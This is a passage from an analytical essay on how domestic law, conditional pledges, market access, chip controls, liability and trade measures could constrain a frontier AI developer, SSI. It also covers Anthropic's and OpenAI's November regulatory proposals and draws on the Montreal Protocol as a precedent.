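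Even mandatory testing can do little to constrain developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework built around testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release. A developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by being slow.

Binding SSI at home depends mostly on the United States. If the United States joined the treaty and Israel didn't, Congress could still bind American companies and citizens working in Tel Aviv, whereas if only Israel joined, SSI's Palo Alto office could continue its work. Israel is also unlikely to join early. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but never ratified it, has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and was not among the first signatories of either of the year's declarations on AI.

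### The statements of 30 November

Amodei outlined a federal law of this kind on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles, and *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) describes them in detail.

- Risk assessment: companies assess the risks when they start to train, use internally or release a frontier model, and publish serious incidents that it causes.
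- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed third parties examine models, and the authorities can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators: independent experts get roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit: a company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can extend the wait.
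- Pacing: the authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. Amodei thinks models cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. The wait would give researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

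Most of these rules could apply to SSI even if it has no product, because they cover training and internal use. But they are for companies at or near the frontier, and regulators may not know whether SSI is one of them until somebody has tested its models.

Anthropic also announced that it had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wants to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied. Smaller research projects continue. It will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% that day. Investors apparently didn't regard the delay as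 a serious loss, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their statement a few hours later. They justify both building AI and limiting it on the grounds that AI should increase people's power over their own lives. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

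According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the statement does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, and it gives governments no particular role. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI does want developers to demonstrate safeguards at each threshold, but SSI could endorse the text without changing anything it does.

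### Whether domestic law buys enough time

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can make it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason is a good argument against a halt by the United States alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that inspectors could also enforce in China. The other two reasons apply in both cases.

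The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks Dario Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, but argues that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. The group's model gives these median delays.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
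|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it kept this up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain. The first row is based on the generous assumptions that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the actual setback would be slightly longer.

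Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If making superintelligence safe took three more years of research, the United States could give up a 12-month lead and still be two years short. It could get those two years only if China slowed down too. Lifland therefore wants Washington to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

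Amodei would rather lengthen the lead. He wants the United States to stop shipments of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China and end Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This might allow more time, although it could also make China less willing to negotiate. They mainly disagree about how long the safety research will take. A domestic law might be enough if the research takes a year, but it will not be if the research takes ten.

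### Pledges that wait for rivals

Developers could bind themselves without a new law if each promised to accept limits once named rivals did the same. Under the milder payoffs in the earlier two-developer example, a company gets 3 if both hold back, 2.5 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A company that promises unconditionally to hold back risks getting 0. With a conditional pledge, it gets 3 if its rival also signs, and if its rival refuses, it keeps racing and gets 2. Signing can't leave it worse off, as long as both keep their word.

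If each company would get a payoff of 4 from racing while the others hold back, each has a reason to cheat once the pledges take effect, so the pledges would need inspections and penalties, much as a treaty would.

Naming the rivals also gives each of them a veto. Suppose a pledge names six developers, each independently 90% likely to sign. If all six must sign, the chance that the pledge takes effect is about 53%. If any five are enough, the chance rises to about 89%, but one developer may then be free to race. SSI could block the pledge in the first case or be the developer left free in the second.

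Sutskever has said that restraint will work only if countries act together, so a conditional promise would fit that view. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if others verifiably did the same, but neither SSI nor anyone else has publicly responded with a matching promise.

These pledges differ from the "if-then commitments" that companies had made by 2024, under which a developer adopts safeguards if its model reaches a dangerous capability. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky 2024) defends those commitments as early drafts for companies to revise. A company can revise such a commitment on its own, but its rivals could hardly rely on a joint pledge it could rewrite the same way.

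Firm pledges between competitors also raise the antitrust problem. Lawyers have begun to advise on it, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Governments could avoid the problem by passing conditional laws instead. Several American states have passed a law on presidential elections that takes effect only once states with a majority of the electoral votes have passed it. Congress could likewise pass a limit on training that takes effect when China adopts an equivalent one.

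### Access to markets

The European Union's AI Act applies to a company anywhere in the world if it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra duties, including assessing risks and protecting the models against theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale.

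SSI can mostly ignore the EU AI Act while it sells nothing. The act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so SSI could train a very dangerous model in California without having to notify the European Commission. If the Commission did find SSI liable, the maximum fine would be 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SSI has no turnover, and €15 million is well under 1% of what it has raised.

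Even companies with many European customers can find gaps in the EU AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the scope of that duty is unclear, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, an online library of software, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia.

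If the EU amended the act to bar any company that had trained a forbidden model from its market, SSI's investors might worry, since they presumably want the company to sell a product eventually. The ban would not worry anyone who expected a superintelligence to make European sales irrelevant.

### Chips, cloud services and money

A government that cannot bind a developer directly may still be able to bind its suppliers. SSI's chips have come from Google and Nvidia, both American companies, so the US government could require them to refuse any customer without a training licence. This would require a new law, because export controls don't stop Nvidia from supplying a company in California. The same law could make cloud companies stop any training run that exceeded the treaty's limit.

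Nvidia and Google also own part of SSI and would profit if it succeeded, so a treaty could hardly rely on them to act voluntarily.

As with chip-making machines, refusing to sell chips does not affect those the buyer already has. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, 10,000 chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A government would have to act before delivery or be able to shut down the data centre. This route would also be much less effective if SSI's methods turned out to need little computing power.

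States could also cut off funding. Since January 2025, American rules have barred investors from funding some Chinese AI companies. A treaty could extend that approach to any developer that refused inspection. SSI depends heavily on investors because it has no customers, although $7 billion would pay for 50 employees and many chips for some time.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a developer pay for harm even if it never signed anything. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he wants this liability to stay in place alongside new rules, so that a company could not escape a claim just by showing that it had followed them. Both men think liability alone is not enough.

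A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. The Decoder reported that SSI was valued at about $30 billion. Suppose SSI took a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, but SSI could lose at most $30 billion, so its own expected loss would be $0.3 billion, or 3% of the expected damage. The threat of lawsuits would give it far too little reason to be careful, especially about disasters that would leave nobody alive to sue.

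Compulsory insurance would take effect earlier, because developers could not train a model without a policy. Insurers would probably demand inspections before they covered SSI, and they might refuse to cover it, which would amount to a ban imposed by private companies. Their funds are also limited. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of cover for each site and share a further pool of roughly $16 billion, and the law caps what they owe beyond that. A similar scheme for AI might cover the damage from a serious cyberattack, but not from losing control of a superintelligence.

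### Trade measures and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for putting pressure on states that stay out of a treaty. Governments signed it in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans that were destroying ozone high in the atmosphere. It took effect on 1 January 1989. This required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so states that consumed little could not bring it into force on their own.

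Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year, and a later amendment banned exports to them from 1993. The article also provided for bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members considered extending this to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided it was impractical. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

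Every UN member had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Its trade rules probably helped, and so did a fund that its members created in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs. China and India joined the protocol in the two years after the fund was created.

In the mid-1970s DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. Around 1980 it helped organise the industry's opposition to further limits and scaled back its search for substitutes. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits and said substitutes would take about five years. On 4 March 1988 it still refused to end production. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on 14 March, by 83 votes to none. The next day a scientific panel led by NASA reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, and on 24 March DuPont said it would phase out CFCs.

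One explanation for the change is that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that CFCs had become a low-profit business, and that a worldwide limit would let DuPont sell more expensive replacements that few competitors could make. The rival explanation is that DuPont was responding first to the threat of regulation. Few customers would have paid extra for a replacement without a law, and by the time DuPont changed its mind, a lawsuit had put the US Environmental Protection Agency under pressure to regulate CFCs at home. The timing suggests that regulation came first, since DuPont lost interest in substitutes when the threat of new rules faded and regained it when the threat returned. Once limits looked likely, DuPont had good reason to want them to apply to foreign rivals too. Science seems to have mattered most in March 1988.

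OpenAI and Anthropic could make a similar move, because MIRI's draft would let them keep selling their existing models. SSI has no such substitute, because the treaty would forbid the only product it set out to make.

Members of an AI treaty could fairly easily enforce bans on trading chips and AI services with non-members. Identifying a car or a drug designed with a forbidden model would be much harder, and the same difficulty defeated the extension of the Montreal Protocol's trade bans to goods made with CFCs. The United States helped lead the Montreal talks, but if it stayed out of an AI treaty, members would have to restrict trade with the country that supplies most of their advanced AI. The restrictions would hardly affect SSI, which has no exports to lose, so this route could bind it only by persuading the United States to join.

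### Moving abroad

SSI could move more easily than most developers because its whole staff would fit on one aeroplane and it already has an office in a second country. A government outside the treaty might offer the company cheap electricity and promise not to inspect it.

But SSI could not take its data centres with it. If the United States and its chip-making partners had joined the treaty, SSI would need a licence to use Nvidia or Google chips in its new home, or would have to use Chinese ones. American law could also apply to American employees abroad and bar American funds from investing. Relocation would therefore be a serious way out of a treaty that covered only SSI's home states, but would work much less well if the treaty also covered its suppliers.

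Larger companies would find it harder to move. Anthropic, for example, has far more staff, customers around the world and shares on the Nasdaq. Threatening to move may still help these companies when they lobby.

### Developers and the law they ask for

A developer that wants regulation can also try to make it weak. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said Congress should not override state laws with a federal law weaker than Anthropic's own framework. That framework included regular risk reports, independent evaluators, civil penalties for false statements and the power to block risky models, according to The Decoder.

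Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), however, reports that in October Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks and overridden certain state laws. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said it was the only federal bill the company had supported and contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. He proposes that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

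His suspicion has a precedent. After activists called for bans on police use of facial recognition, Washington state passed a much milder law, supported by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) use that case to argue that a weak law can do as much harm as none, because it makes business as usual look legitimate. They were criticising an earlier article by Amodei, and feared a federal law that would stop states from going further. In November he asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

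Some supporters of a single national law are not trying to weaken it. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that different rules in different states are costly and confusing. A treaty would require some uniformity anyway, because the federal government would be responsible for every state's compliance.

A treaty would make a domestic law harder to weaken, since a government that passed anything below the agreed minimum would breach the treaty. But developers can lobby negotiators too. If Congress passed a weak law first, American diplomats might refuse to accept stricter terms in the talks.

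Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would avoid the argument over thresholds by outlawing superintelligence permanently and pausing advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. It would apply to SSI's central purpose whatever the company's revenue.

### What each route needs from states

The routes are in order from the least government action to the most. The last column assumes that SSI has nothing on sale.

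| Route | Least it needs from states | Effect on SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledges | No new law, though perhaps assurance on antitrust | None unless SSI signs |
| Liability | Courts in a country where the company has assets | Weak before any harm occurs |
| Market access | A law in one large market, which the EU already has | Very small |
| Home-state law | A statute and a capable regulator in the United States | Strong in Palo Alto, partial in Tel Aviv |
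| Chips and cloud services | An American statute, plus help from other chip-making countries if SSI moves | Strong before delivery, weaker afterwards |
| Trade measures | A large coalition willing to restrict trade | Indirect |

Chip controls and home-state law affect SSI the most, and both depend on the United States. Congress could pass either without waiting for a treaty. But an American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and according to InfoCom, Trump has already cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for milder rules.
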